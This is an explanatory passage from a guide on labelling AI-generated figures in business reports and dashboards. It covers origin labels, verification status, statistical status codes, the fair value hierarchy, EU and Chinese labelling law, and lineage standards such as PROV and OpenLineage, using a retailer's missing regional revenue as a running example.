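# Labelling AI-generated figures in business reports and dashboards

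## How figures reach a business report and where models enter

A business report contains figures about a company, such as its sales, costs or stock. A dashboard shows the same kind of figures on a screen and updates them automatically. Readers of either could once assume that every figure was calculated, correctly or not, from the company's records. That assumption is no longer safe, because companies now use AI models to write queries, read documents, fill gaps and draft commentary. A figure copied from a ledger can appear next to one that a language model made up, in the same font and with the same number of decimal places. Labelling AI-generated figures means marking each figure so that readers can tell how it was produced and whether anyone has checked it.

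### From the till to the dashboard

On 14 August a customer in a northern branch of a clothing retailer buys a coat for 80.00. The till records the shop, time, product, price, tax and means of payment as a row of data. This makes the till a *source system*, the place where a company first records a business event. A payroll system is also a source system, and so is the ledger, which holds the company's formal accounts. The till posts its takings to the ledger at the end of the day. Every later step copies the original record, converts it or adds it to other figures, rather than recording the sale afresh.

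Overnight, a program reads the new entries in the ledger and the tills and copies them elsewhere. Engineers call this step *extraction*, and they call the regular flow of data from one system a *feed*. Feeds fail fairly often. For example, a region's entries may not arrive because a connection dropped or someone renamed a column.

The copies land in a *data warehouse*, a database that combines data from many source systems so that analysts can use it without slowing down the tills. Other programs then clean the data, removing duplicates and matching shop numbers to regions. The coat may now appear in two tables, as its own row in the first and as part of a row for the shop's daily takings in the second. A table's *grain* is what each row represents. Mistaking it can easily lead to errors, because counting rows gives the number of items sold in the first table but the number of shop-days in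 the second.

Someone also has to decide what "revenue" means, such as whether it includes sales tax and whether a coat returned in October reduces September's revenue. These decisions make up a *metric definition*, which consists of a formula and filters that select which entries count. If the coat's price of 80.00 included 20% tax and the definition leaves tax out, the coat adds 66.67 to revenue. A *query*, usually in the database language SQL, applies the definition to a region and a period, and the dashboard shows the result as "North, 4.20m".

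The whole chain is called the *reporting pipeline*. A figure's *provenance* is the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Engineers call this record *lineage* when it covers whole tables and columns and shows which feed which. A figure such as 4.20m has meaning only through its *binding*, the link to what it measures: an entity (North), a concept (revenue without tax), a period (the third quarter), a unit (millions) and a scope (all shops, say, or only those open for a year).

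### The retailer's third quarter

Suppose that the feed from the retailer's western region failed during the quarter, and that a model supplied the missing number.

| Region | Third-quarter revenue (millions) | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4.20 | Ledger |
| South | 3.10 | Ledger |
| East | 2.70 | Ledger |
| West | 2.00 | Supplied by a model after the data feed failed |
| Total | 12.00 | Sum of the four regions |

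The total a year earlier was 11.00m, so headline growth is 9.1%. An ordinary dashboard would show the first two columns but not the third.

West's 2.00m is a *model-generated figure*, meaning that an AI or statistical model produced it, rather than a source system recording it or fixed code computing it from source data. It may be close to the true number, which could turn out to be 1.98m when the feed recovers. But the three regions in the ledger add up to only 10.00m, so the company has grown only if West took more than 1.00m. Every 0.11m of error in West's figure changes the growth rate by one percentage point. If West took 1.50m, growth was 4.5%, about half the headline rate.

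### Where a model can enter

One way models add figures to a report is by filling gaps in the data, as in West. Statisticians filled gaps long before language models existed, for instance by carrying forward last year's value, and they usually left a note. A language model working as an agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps) may not leave a note, and may insert a value where ordinary code would have stopped with an error.

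A model can also write the query. A manager types "how did the North do last quarter?", the model turns the question into SQL, and the database computes the answer. The answer is not model-generated in the sense above, since fixed code computed it from recorded data, but the model chose what to compute and can choose badly. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) separates queries that fail to run, which are obvious and do little harm, from queries that run and return a plausible wrong number because the question had two valid readings, the warehouse could not answer it, or a column had gone out of use. The baseline systems it tested, including a directly prompted model with 32 billion parameters, wrote valid SQL but gave true business answers only 27.5 to 30% of the time. Those models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the benchmark counts ambiguous and unanswerable questions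 that other tests leave out. A current model on a tidy warehouse may still make the same kinds of error, but the rate is weak evidence of how often it would.

Most of these mistakes involve company-specific knowledge rather than programming. *EntSQL* (2026) sorted 982 failed queries by one model, Qwen 3.6 Max, and found that 54.6% had a wrong filter: a missing condition, a superfluous one, a wrong code, or a condition on the wrong column. Another 14.4% used the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit, and 10.0% added things up wrongly. *GROUND* (2026) lists further types, including changing or inventing the formula for an approved metric, and double-counting because the query uses the wrong grain (level of detail), such as counting each line of a garage repair order as a separate order. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) points out that, to avoid such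 errors, an agent needs the company's own metric definitions and rules for which source takes precedence when two disagree.

*BI-Agent and BI-Bench* (2026) reports that a small model given extra training and tools picked the wrong table 67% less often than the original model without tools, and made 50% fewer errors in reshaping tables.

Models can also extract figures from documents. Landlords' statements, suppliers' invoices and franchisees' returns often arrive as PDFs, and a model can read the amount due and enter it in a table. The true value is already in the document, and the model has to transcribe it and match it to the right supplier and month.

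Forecasts differ from all of these because no source system can contain the actual figures yet. Readers generally know that next year's revenue is a forecast, but they are less likely to know that a "third quarter" figure on a dashboard combines two months from the ledger with a forecast for September.

Finally, a model can write a number directly into a cell, a chart or a sentence. Excel had a function for this. In 2025 ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, showed how a formula beginning =COPILOT could use a model to turn a block of cells into quarterly sales totals, which it appeared to do correctly. Microsoft advised against using the function for numerical calculations or financial reporting, and warned that the result might change whenever the sheet recalculated. The function never left the preview channels, and Microsoft decided to end it, allowing no new =COPILOT formulas after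 14 September 2026. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* recommended converting existing results to static values. This keeps the numbers but deletes the formula, the only thing in the cell that showed a model had produced them. The newer Copilot in Excel has an editing mode that, according to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, edits the workbook directly. If such an edit leaves a plain value instead of a formula, nothing in the cell shows that a model produced it.

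Commentary has the weakest link to the data, because a sentence such as "West grew 6% on strong online demand" has no formula or query behind it. Both the figure and the explanation may be wrong. *GROUND* treats unsupported explanations as a separate type of error, such as when a model attributes a fall in revenue to staffing without evidence.

### Fabricated, miscopied and misattributed figures

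Wrong figures from models come in three kinds, and it pays to keep them apart because different checks catch them.

A **fabricated** figure has no source, so there is nothing in any system to compare it with. *LLMs, Workfront & Challenging Conversations* (KatherineLa, 2026) gives one person's account of this. The forum post, by an administrator of Workfront, Adobe's work-management software, describes colleagues who export data, have an AI tool design a dashboard around it, and then ask for the dashboard to go live with metrics calculated from data that the tool had invented.

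A **miscopied** figure has a source, but its value changed in copying, as when East's 2.70m becomes 2.07m. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured how often such errors occur when a model only has to re-present data it already has. The test ran 200 trials on a commercially operated AI travel agent, with frozen flight data as the reference. In the three formats where the model rewrote the data, 11 to 13% of the cells were corrupted, with no error message. This shows that plain copying can introduce errors. It does not give a rate of wrong numbers, because Hoang counted shortened names and dropped rows as well as wrong times, and results for flight lists may not carry over to ledgers.

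A **misattributed** figure is a real value, correctly copied, but attached to the wrong label. *Hallucinations in AI Analytics*, a data-visualisation writer's account that was online by July 2026, describes asking an older version of ChatGPT for a line chart of monthly sales. The model sorted the months alphabetically and then numbered the axis from 1 to 12. All twelve values came from the dataset, but each appeared under the wrong month, because no month keeps its calendar position in alphabetical order. The writer noticed only because the data had been made up for the exercise and sales should have been rising. A later section covers how often models misattribute figures.

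All three look like correct figures on the page, because nothing in a number shows how it was produced. A dashboard that rounds everything to two decimals makes an estimate that may be off by half a million look as precise as a ledger entry. Models also tend to produce values of a plausible size, so scanning for absurd ones finds nothing. Checking the sums does not help much either. If East appears as 2.07m, the total recalculates to 11.37m and the column still adds up, but growth drops from 9.1% to 3.4%. A misattributed figure can even pass a search of the warehouse, because the number is stored there.

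### Incidents and surveys

The clearest documented case involving figures was a small one. The same writer and three other specialists host an online show, Chart Chat, and each remade a chart of active workers and retirees for it. One of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a dashboard with large headline numbers. One headline gave 2008 as the year of the "peak worker surplus", the widest gap between workers and retirees, and also gave the wrong amount for that year, which should have been 2.4 million. The gap was widest in 2001, at 5.1 million, as the dashboard's own line chart showed, but all four specialists missed the error. The wrong amount was found after someone asked a question in an informal session following the show, and the wrong year was found only when the writer began describing the first mistake.

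Claude had put the headline numbers into the page's HTML as fixed text, so nothing recalculated them from the data, and the error carried over into each new version. *Hallucinations in AI Analytics* says it is unclear where the model first went wrong. But the case shows that a typed number can contradict the chart beside it through several rounds of revision, even with four experts looking at the page.

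KPMG's withdrawn report is better known but less relevant here. KPMG published *Total Experience*, on customer service and AI agents, in October 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (12 June 2026) found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, and that around half of the claims that relied on those citations seemed fake or misattributed. GPTZero sells a tool for finding such citations, but it published its verdict on each one, so others can check the count. London's transport authority, the Swiss railways, the bank UBS and Britain's NHS all disputed what KPMG had written about their use of AI when the *Financial Times* asked them, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). KPMG removed the report and said in a statement that it was reviewing how the report came to be published (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife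 with AI hallucinations*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) still lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

The errors in KPMG's report were mostly claims about what companies do. Only a couple of the findings concern figures, and those are less certain. User numbers for the health-booking company Doctolib seem to date from 2022, so they would be attributed to the wrong period. The report also cited KPMG research as showing that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, while in a KPMG survey from the same month 71% called it "a top investment priority". Sherman treats this as a hallucination, but GPTZero allows that there may be a plausible explanation. Trade publications had already repeated the 55% figure.

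A Deloitte report for a Canadian province is somewhat more relevant to figures. Fortune (2025) reported in November that it drew conclusions for cost-effectiveness analyses from academic papers that did not exist. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations, said the corrections to citations did not affect the findings, and denied that AI wrote the report. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations* reported similar allegations about several PwC reports.

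Nobody has measured well how common wrong AI figures are in ordinary company reports. The surveys that seem to answer the question come mostly from firms with something to sell. Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026) reports that 74% of business users, and 91% of daily users, have "shipped" work based on a wrong AI number. It surveyed just over 100 people, of whom 44 were daily users, so the 91% represents about 40 people reporting on themselves. Databox sells an analytics product that it presents as the remedy. The survey question is also unsuited to estimating an error rate, because someone who used a thousand AI figures and got one wrong counts the same as someone who got half of them wrong.

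Headlines overstate such results further. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports a survey in which more than six in ten financial professionals believe that flawed AI content has reached clients. The survey measured what individuals believe, not how many firms have sent errors.

The most quoted number is a worldwide loss of $67.4 billion from AI hallucinations in 2024. Spivack (2025), in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, credits it to "AllAboutAI, 2025", and Four Dots' *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year* uses it to introduce the company's own product. Repeating the figure adds no evidence for it, and no business case for labelling should cite it until someone can trace it to a method.

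## Choosing what to label and what the label says

A number doesn't show where it came from, so the company has to add that information and first decide how much to include. The simplest scheme puts one "AI" mark on every figure that a model produced or changed. The alternative is to sort figures into several classes and give each figure an *origin label*, which shows how it was produced.

### One mark or six classes

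Staff need almost no training to apply a single mark, and readers already know it from images and articles. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses one for published content, the letters "AI", with an optional second layer for "generated" or "modified".

The mark is too coarse for figures. At the retailer, it would cover a total that the database computed from a model's query, an amount that a model read from an invoice, West's 2.00m, and a number that a chatbot made up. Readers could not tell from the mark whether to reread the query, open the invoice, wait for the data feed or delete the number. Staff will also disagree about what counts as AI, since some people would include a regression fitted to ten years of sales and others would call it ordinary statistics. As models enter more steps of the reporting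 pipeline, nearly every figure will carry the mark, and it will no longer help readers tell figures apart.

Six classes avoid most of this:

| Origin label | What it means | How to check the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Copied unchanged from a source system | Look up the entry |
| Computed by fixed code | Result of a stored formula or query that runs the same way each time | Test the formula, then rerun it |
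| Computed by model-written code | Result of a query that a model wrote for this one request | Compare the query with the metric definition |
| Extracted from a document by a model | Read from an invoice, statement or return | Open the document at the right page |
| Estimated by a statistical model | Inferred from other data by a method that someone can rerun | Compare earlier estimates with what happened |
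| Stated by a language model without a source | No record, document or calculation behind it | Nothing to check, so replace or remove it |

The classes are separate because each calls for a different check. A company can use the same rule to change the list, merging two classes if a checker would do the same thing for both and splitting a class if its figures need different checks.

The boundary between "model-written" and "computed by fixed code" needs to be decided in advance. A model may well have written parts of the nightly pipeline too, and if all of that code counted as "model-written", most of the dashboard would get that label. A workable test is whether the code was already stored under a version number before anyone asked for the figure. Stored code repeats its mistakes, so someone can find them and fix them permanently. A query written for a single question runs once, and nobody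 sees it again unless the system keeps it. If an analyst saves that query and reruns it every month, the later results count as computed by fixed code.

Once a model has read a figure from an invoice and entered it in the ledger, the figure looks like any other ledger entry. It should keep the label "extracted", so someone has to attach the label when the figure is entered.

Whether a figure is "estimated" or "stated" depends on whether anyone can reproduce it. If a language model runs a regression on West's past sales and the result is 2.00m, the figure is estimated. If a manager asks the model what West's sales probably were and gets 2.00m, the same figure is stated, without a source.

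The retailer can store all six classes but show fewer on the dashboard, since readers probably don't keep six categories in mind and staff will probably assign some labels wrongly. It could leave recorded and fixed-code figures unmarked, label the results of model-written queries and extractions "model-assisted", label estimates "estimate", and keep unsourced numbers off the page. Storing all six classes lets it change that grouping whenever readers find it confusing, whereas a company that stored only "AI" could not work out the classes afterwards.

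### Why verification needs its own field

An origin label does not show whether a figure is right. A cashier can record a wrong figure by keying in 800.00 for an 80.00 coat, and a chatbot can make up a number that happens to be correct. Bontcheva and colleagues write in the EU code that the label informs people about artificial origin and does not aim to tell them how trustworthy the content is.

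The label therefore needs a second field, *verification status*, to record whether anyone has checked the figure against its source, and how. A figure's origin is fixed when the figure is created, but its verification status starts at "unchecked", changes with each check, and should return to "unchecked" whenever the value changes. With only one field, marking West "checked" would overwrite "estimated", and the next reader would mistake the figure for ledger revenue.

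Suppose the retailer's accountants have matched the North and South figures to the ledger but have not yet checked East's, and that a statistical model fitted to earlier quarters produced West's figure.

| Figure | Value (millions) | Origin label | Verification status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4.20 | Computed by fixed code | Matched to ledger |
| South | 3.10 | Computed by fixed code | Matched to ledger |
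| East | 2.70 | Computed by fixed code | Unchecked |
| West | 2.00 | Estimated by a statistical model | Unchecked: no ledger data yet |
| Total | 12.00 | Computed by fixed code, includes an estimate | Addition checked, East and West unchecked |

North is "computed" and not "recorded" because 4.20m is the sum of many till entries with the tax taken out; only the single sale of a coat is a recorded figure. A single "AI" mark would miss East because no model produced or changed it, so East would look as safe as North even though it could contain a copying error. The status column names the check instead of using a general word such as "verified" because checking the addition and matching to the ledger catch different errors, and a reader who sees "verified" on the total might assume both were done.

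Once the feed recovers and the ledger shows 1.98m for West, the retailer can replace the estimate. The label for West then changes to "computed by fixed code", and growth falls from 9.1% to 8.9%. If the report has already gone out with 2.00m, that figure remains an estimate and only its status changes, to something like "compared with ledger, 0.02m too high".

### Status codes in official statistics

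Statistical offices have worked with such labels for years. The figures that national offices send to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, include counts, estimates and missing values, and the offices attach a *flag* to each value. Mészáros's *Aggregating flags* defines a flag as an attribute of a cell that gives additional qualitative information about its value.

The most widely shared set of codes belongs to SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) has 23 codes, and Eurostat uses a shorter list based on them. Several fit the retailer well:

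| SDMX code | Eurostat flag | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Normal value | North's revenue |
| E | e | Estimated by the body that sends the figure | West's own office estimates its revenue |
| I | i | Imputed by the body that receives the figure | Head office fills the gap for West |
| F | f | Forecast of a quantity that does not exist yet | Fourth-quarter revenue |
| P | p | Provisional: usual method, revision almost certain | Revenue before October's returns |
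| V | none | Unvalidated, as received | A franchisee's return on arrival |
| R | none | Leaves out a subcategory that belongs in it | A total of 10.00m without West |

The definitions are more precise than most companies' labels. A figure is an estimate if it describes something that already exists and a forecast if it describes something that doesn't yet, so a "third quarter" figure that includes a guess for September is an estimate once September is over. The codes E and I show who made the estimate, which matters when staff at head office know less about a region than staff in the region do. With the code R, a dashboard can leave the gap unfilled, show 10.00m and mark it as incomplete, though dashboards seldom do this.

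The list is a weaker model for keeping origin and verification separate, because its codes represent different concepts. "Estimated" describes origin, "unvalidated" describes verification, and "suppressed" describes confidentiality. SDMX acknowledges this and says the codes share one list for practical and historical reasons. A value can also need two codes at once. SDMX's *OBS_STATUS* gives the example of an estimate that coincides with a change of method, and a field that holds only one code can't record both facts.

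Eionet, Europe's environmental data network, publishes a code list with the same mixture, with "record is confirmed as correct" next to codes for missing data. The list uses A for a confirmed record, but SDMX uses it for a normal value. If someone copied an A from an SDMX file into a system that used the Eionet list, a normal value would be labelled as confirmed. A company is safer storing labels as words. Eurostat has moved towards separate fields by keeping confidentiality in its own list since 27 January 2025.

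A company should not copy SDMX's default value. Where the status is optional and nobody has filled it in, users may assume "A", normal. That is reasonable for a statistical office that reviews its data before sending them. But when an agent in a company's pipeline inserts a value without a note, it also leaves the status empty, so users would take the figures that most need a label to be normal. SDMX's November 2025 revision added a code for "unknown", which is a much better default.

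These codes also give little detail about method. SDMX's "estimated" covers everything from a well-tested procedure to experimental data of low quality. Schemes with more origin classes already exist. Eionet's *Flags (for obsStatus)* includes codes from 2014 that separate official data, values imputed by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, its estimates from previous years, and other UN estimates. But neither SDMX nor Eurostat has a code for a result from a query written by a model, or for a number with no source.

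### The fair value hierarchy

Accountants have a labelling scheme for a narrower problem. They report some assets at *fair value*, the price a sale would bring on the reporting date, and for many of those assets nobody can look up a price. The international standard IFRS 13 and its American counterpart, ASC 820, sort such valuations by how far outsiders could observe the inputs:

- **Level 1** uses quoted prices, without adjustment, for identical items in an active market. Shares in a large listed company belong here.
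- **Level 2** uses other inputs that people can observe directly or indirectly, such as market interest rates or prices of similar items. An ordinary interest-rate swap is usually Level 2.
- **Level 3** depends on inputs that nobody outside can observe, for example management's own forecast of the cash that an unlisted start-up will earn.

Most valuations combine several inputs and take the lowest level among the significant ones. A valuation that uses market interest rates and an assumed growth rate is Level 3 if the assumption changes the result a lot. Under the standards, deciding which inputs are significant is a matter of judgement. By the same logic, the retailer's total of 12.00m would count as an estimate because its growth rate depends so heavily on West. An estimate of 0.01m for one small shop would not change the total's class.

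Labelling schemes for AI can borrow from the fair value hierarchy, which sorts results by their inputs rather than by technique. The same cash-flow model can give a Level 2 or a Level 3 result depending on the inputs the accountant uses. Similarly, one language model can copy one amount from an attached invoice and generate another from what it learned in training. The origin classes separate those two figures, whereas the model's name on a label would not.

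A company generally has to disclose more for Level 3 values: the important unobservable inputs, how the balance changed over the year, and how sensitive the value is to its assumptions. Readers who distrust the value can then examine what it is based on. An "estimated" label on a dashboard should likewise link to the method, the data behind the figure and its past errors. The extra work gives people a reason to argue for a better label, so whoever produces the figure should not make the final decision on how it is labelled.

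The hierarchy applies only to fair values, so it doesn't cover revenue or headcount. A level also doesn't show whether anyone checked the figure. If someone copies the price of the wrong share, the holding is still Level 1. Every level is meant for a figure that somebody arrived at through a valuation, so there is no level for a fabricated one.

### Label the cell, the column or the report

| Where the label goes | Cost | What it hides |
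|---|---|---|
| Whole report | One sentence, written once | Which figures came from a model, and how many |
| Column | One entry per column | Exceptions, such as West among ledger figures |
| Cell | A code beside each value, which every later step has to carry | Little about origin, though many marks crowd the page |

A notice that "this dashboard may contain AI-generated figures" casts as much doubt on the North figure as on the West figure, and it stays up after the feed recovers. It protects the company a little, but readers can't use it to decide which figures to check.

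A column label works when one process produces every figure in the column, as with a column of forecasts. The retailer's revenue column is mixed, so "ledger" would be false for one row, and "ledger and estimates" wouldn't show which row is the estimate. The retailer could put ledger revenue and estimated revenue in separate columns, but people usually start by adding the two, and the total would again mix them.

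Only labels on cells single out West. They take up little space, since origin and verification codes for ten million figures come to about 20 megabytes at one byte per code. Most of the work is in changing every program in the pipeline to write the codes and pass them on. The labels also add clutter for readers. Eurostat's publication rules call it questionable whether estimates always need a flag, but they also require the EU total to be flagged as estimated when one country's value is.

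The best compromise is probably to store a label for every cell and display only the exceptions, counting "unknown" as an exception. An unmarked figure then has only one meaning, and a figure that has lost its label is marked "unknown". Each number in the commentary needs the same treatment, because a notice above a paragraph has the same problem as a report-wide notice, on a smaller scale.

### What the law requires

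The EU's AI Act does not apply to most internal business figures, but two duties in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, could matter here. *Providers*, the companies that develop an AI system or have one developed, must mark its synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. *Deployers*, the organisations that use such a system, must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

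Numbers can count as text. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), text means characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read and interpret. But the Commission then takes several things out of the marking duty:

- short sequences of numbers, and data labels
- SQL queries and other source code
- the output of systems that extract and structure data for internal analysis without summarising it

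West's 2.00m in a cell therefore needs no mark, and neither does a model's query or an invoice amount that a model reads for internal analysis. The exclusion does not define "short", so it is less certain that a long generated table is exempt. The Commission treats AI summaries as content that needs marking, so AI commentary needs a mark.

Some business-to-business and industrial systems are exempt, but only if the output meets all three conditions. It must be strictly technical, it must be meant only for a limited and predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and the company must not intend it for outsiders and must have safeguards against misuse. An internal dashboard can meet the conditions on audience, but it is doubtful that a paragraph about western sales is "strictly technical", given that the Commission's examples include engineering designs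 and predictive maintenance.

The marking duty falls on the software vendor if the retailer buys its commentary tool, and on the retailer if it builds one and puts it into service under its own name. In their voluntary code, Bontcheva and colleagues require no watermark for text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), which would exempt most dashboard comments, but they ask for signed metadata when the text is in a file such as a PDF or Word document.

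The disclosure duty does not cover internal reports, because the European Commission does not count text on a corporate network as published. It covers investor reports on a listed company's website, unless a competent person has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after sign-off, so a public dashboard whose commentary a model rewrites every night would probably need the label. Under the exemption, readers of reviewed text need not be told that a model wrote it, so a company should record AI authorship and human review in separate fields.

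For providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August, the grace period for meeting the marking duty ended on 2 December 2026, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

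The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, but do not mention figures separately. They provide for explicit labels that users can see and implicit labels inside the file. Under Article 4, one notice at the start or end of a text can be enough, so a compliant label need not show which number a model produced. The Measures and the accompanying technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025.

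These duties bind online service providers that fall under earlier regulations. One of these, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), exempts companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Another, the agency's *Provisions on Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* (2022), applies to internet information services. Judging by their scope articles, which don't mention dashboards, an internal dashboard seems to fall outside both. A retailer that offered shoppers in China a public chatbot quoting prices or stock levels could not rely on the exemption.

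## Recording where a figure came from when it is created

The record behind an origin label is easiest to write when the figure is created. When a program fills the gap for West, it has the model's version, the query and the input data in memory. If a director asks about the 2.00m three weeks later, the model may have a new version and the input table may have new rows, so an analyst without that record would have to guess how the figure was produced.

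### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has had a general vocabulary for such records since 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, describe provenance with three types:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or West's 2.00m.
- An **activity** takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Fitting a model to past sales is one.
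- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, a company or a running program, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent".

PROV defines relations between the three. A *generation* link connects West's figure to the program run that produced it, and a *usage* link connects the run to the sales table it read. A *delegation* link connects the program to the finance department it runs for. In PROV, whoever delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so the department that chose to use a model remains partly responsible even when the record names the model.

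PROV defines an entity by its fixed aspects, such as location, so a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can count as two entities. West's estimate of 2.00m and the ledger's later 1.98m are likewise two entities with separate histories, one from a model and one from the tills. When the feed recovers, the retailer should keep the first record and write the correction as a second one, because overwriting the old value would attach the ledger's figure to the model's history.

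PROV also separates use from *derivation*, which requires that one entity influenced another. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. A language model can have the whole ledger table in its prompt and still write a number from somewhere else, so the label "Inputs: ledger" is accurate for many fabricated figures. PROV leaves it to others to establish whether a derivation exists.

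### The record for West

Here is a record for West's estimate, with invented names for the programs and tables:

| Field | Content | PROV term |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | q3-west-01 | Identifier of the entity |
| Value | 2.00 | Entity |
| Binding | West, revenue without tax, third quarter of 2026, millions, all shops | Attributes of the entity |
| Origin label | Estimated by a statistical model | Attribute of the entity |
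| Verification status | Unchecked: no ledger data yet | Attribute of the entity |
| Produced by | Gap-filling job, run 7731, started because the West feed failed | Activity |
| Model and version | seasonal-revenue 2.3, settings file 14 | Software agent |
| Query | `SELECT quarter, revenue FROM regional_revenue WHERE region = 'West' AND quarter < '2026-Q3'` | Plan |
| Prompt | None, since no language model took part | Plan |
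| Inputs | regional_revenue, snapshot 8841, 12 earlier quarters | Entities used |
| Time | 2 October 2026, 06:14 UTC | Time of generation |
| Responsible department | Group finance | Agent that delegated the work |
| Approved by | Head of group reporting, 2 October 2026, 09:40 UTC, for display as an estimate | Agent of a second activity |

A *plan* in PROV is a set of steps that an agent intends to follow, so both a query and a prompt fit the definition. Plans are also entities, so they can have their own versions and history.

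The record names a snapshot of the input table because the table changes every night. Without the snapshot number, someone who reran the query in November might get different inputs and wrongly conclude that the model had malfunctioned. The record also needs the model's exact version, because "latest" may refer to a different version a month later.

Approval is a separate activity, so it has its own time and agent. The head of group reporting agreed to show the number as an estimate, but nobody compared it with the ledger, so its verification status stays "unchecked".

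If a language model had produced the figure, the prompt field would need the full text the model received, including the manager's question, standing instructions and any attached documents. The retailer should also store the model's raw response, because rerunning the same prompt can produce a different number. If a prompt contains payroll data or customers' names, the record can hold a reference to a copy in restricted storage instead.

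### Jobs, runs and datasets

Nobody will fill in such a record by hand for every figure, so the pipeline has to produce most of it. OpenLineage is an open standard for this, in which a *job* is a defined task, a *run* is one execution of that task, and a *dataset* is a table or file. When a job runs, it sends an *event*, a short message listing the datasets the run read and wrote. The example in OpenLineage's *Dataset Facets* has one tax table as input and another as output, each with the name of its database.

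OpenLineage puts extra details in attachments called *facets*. It has standard facets for a job's source code, SQL text and owner, and for a dataset's version. It also allows custom facets, where the retailer could record the model's version, the prompt and the approver.

OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* records column-level lineage, which shows the input columns behind each output column. In its example, a query computes delivery time as the minutes between the order time and delivery time columns, and the lineage connects the new column to both. If someone later discovers that the order times were in the wrong time zone, they can list every column the mistake affected.

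Events can create false connections because OpenLineage has assumed that every input of a job feeds every output, as Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues explain in *Toward More Precise Lineage*. Suppose one nightly job at the retailer reads the ledger and the staff rota, and writes a revenue table and a headcount table. Software that reads the event would draw four connections, including one from the rota to revenue, although only two are real. Column-level lineage can remove the false ones, but many tools can identify only which tables feed which, not which columns. Obuchowski and colleagues propose new facets that state each connection explicitly. The proposal is experimental, though OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet* already documents one of these facets.

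The same proposal addresses data that a job fetches from an external service. Such data has no tracked dataset upstream, and OpenLineage had no place to record details of what the job did. A call to a hosted language model is one example. An event in the older form would show a table with no inputs.

Even perfect column-level lineage has the same weakness as a column label. It lists the ledger and the gap-filling job as sources of the revenue column, but doesn't show which source each row came from. The retailer fixes this by adding a column to the revenue table that holds a record number for each row, so that West's row points to q3-west-01. Readers can then use the lineage to trace data between tables and the record number to trace an individual figure.

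### Three ways to obtain lineage

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing SQL | A program reads stored queries and works out which columns feed which | Steps outside SQL, and whether the query ever ran |
| Instrumenting the job | The running software reports what it reads and writes | Software without a connector, and work that people do in files |
| Declaring by hand | Someone describes the connection in a catalogue | Whatever that person forgot, or has changed since |

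**Parsing** takes little work, since the queries already exist and nobody has to change the pipeline. It works poorly when a program assembles the query from fragments at run time, and it can't cover a model-written query unless the system saves the query text. But it is good at finding typed-in numbers. If an AI agent runs `INSERT INTO revenue VALUES ('West', 2.00)`, a parser finds no input column behind the 2.00. A company can treat every such value in a revenue table as "unknown" until somebody explains it.

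**Instrumentation** records what actually ran and when, which makes it the best basis for the West record. OpenLineage's *Column-Level Lineage* says column-level lineage is on by default for Spark, a widely used system for processing large datasets. The connector reads Spark's plan of the calculation, which contains the expressions that turn input columns into output columns, so nobody has to describe them. Other tools each need a connector too. OpenLineage's project overview warns that connectors built outside a tool can break when the tool is updated. If a connector stops sending events, the lineage graph may look as though the job no longer exists.

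**Declaration** is the only one of the three that can cover a step performed by a person, such as a regional manager phoning in a correction. OpenLineage's newer facet accepts connections from a hand-maintained catalogue. Declarations tend to go out of date, and people may describe how the process is supposed to work rather than how it does work.

All three are weakest with spreadsheets. For example, an analyst might download the revenue table, ask an AI assistant to fill in the figure for West, and upload the file again. Lineage would start at the upload and omit the AI edit. A parser can detect the upload but not the edit. An instrumented job would correctly record that `regional_adjustments.xlsx` fed the revenue table, but that record wouldn't distinguish West from the three untouched regions. The catalogue entry might read "manual adjustments by finance".

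The upload itself has to require an origin label and a source for every row that differs from the download, and mark rows without them as "unknown". More lineage software won't solve the problem. Analysts will find the requirement annoying, and some will choose whichever label gets the file accepted. That is still better than having no label, because the upload also records who chose it.

### How complete lineage is at banks

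Banks have tried harder than anyone to trace their figures, because their supervisors insist on it. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published BCBS 239, a document on how banks should combine and report data about their risks. It gave the largest banks three years to comply with eleven principles.

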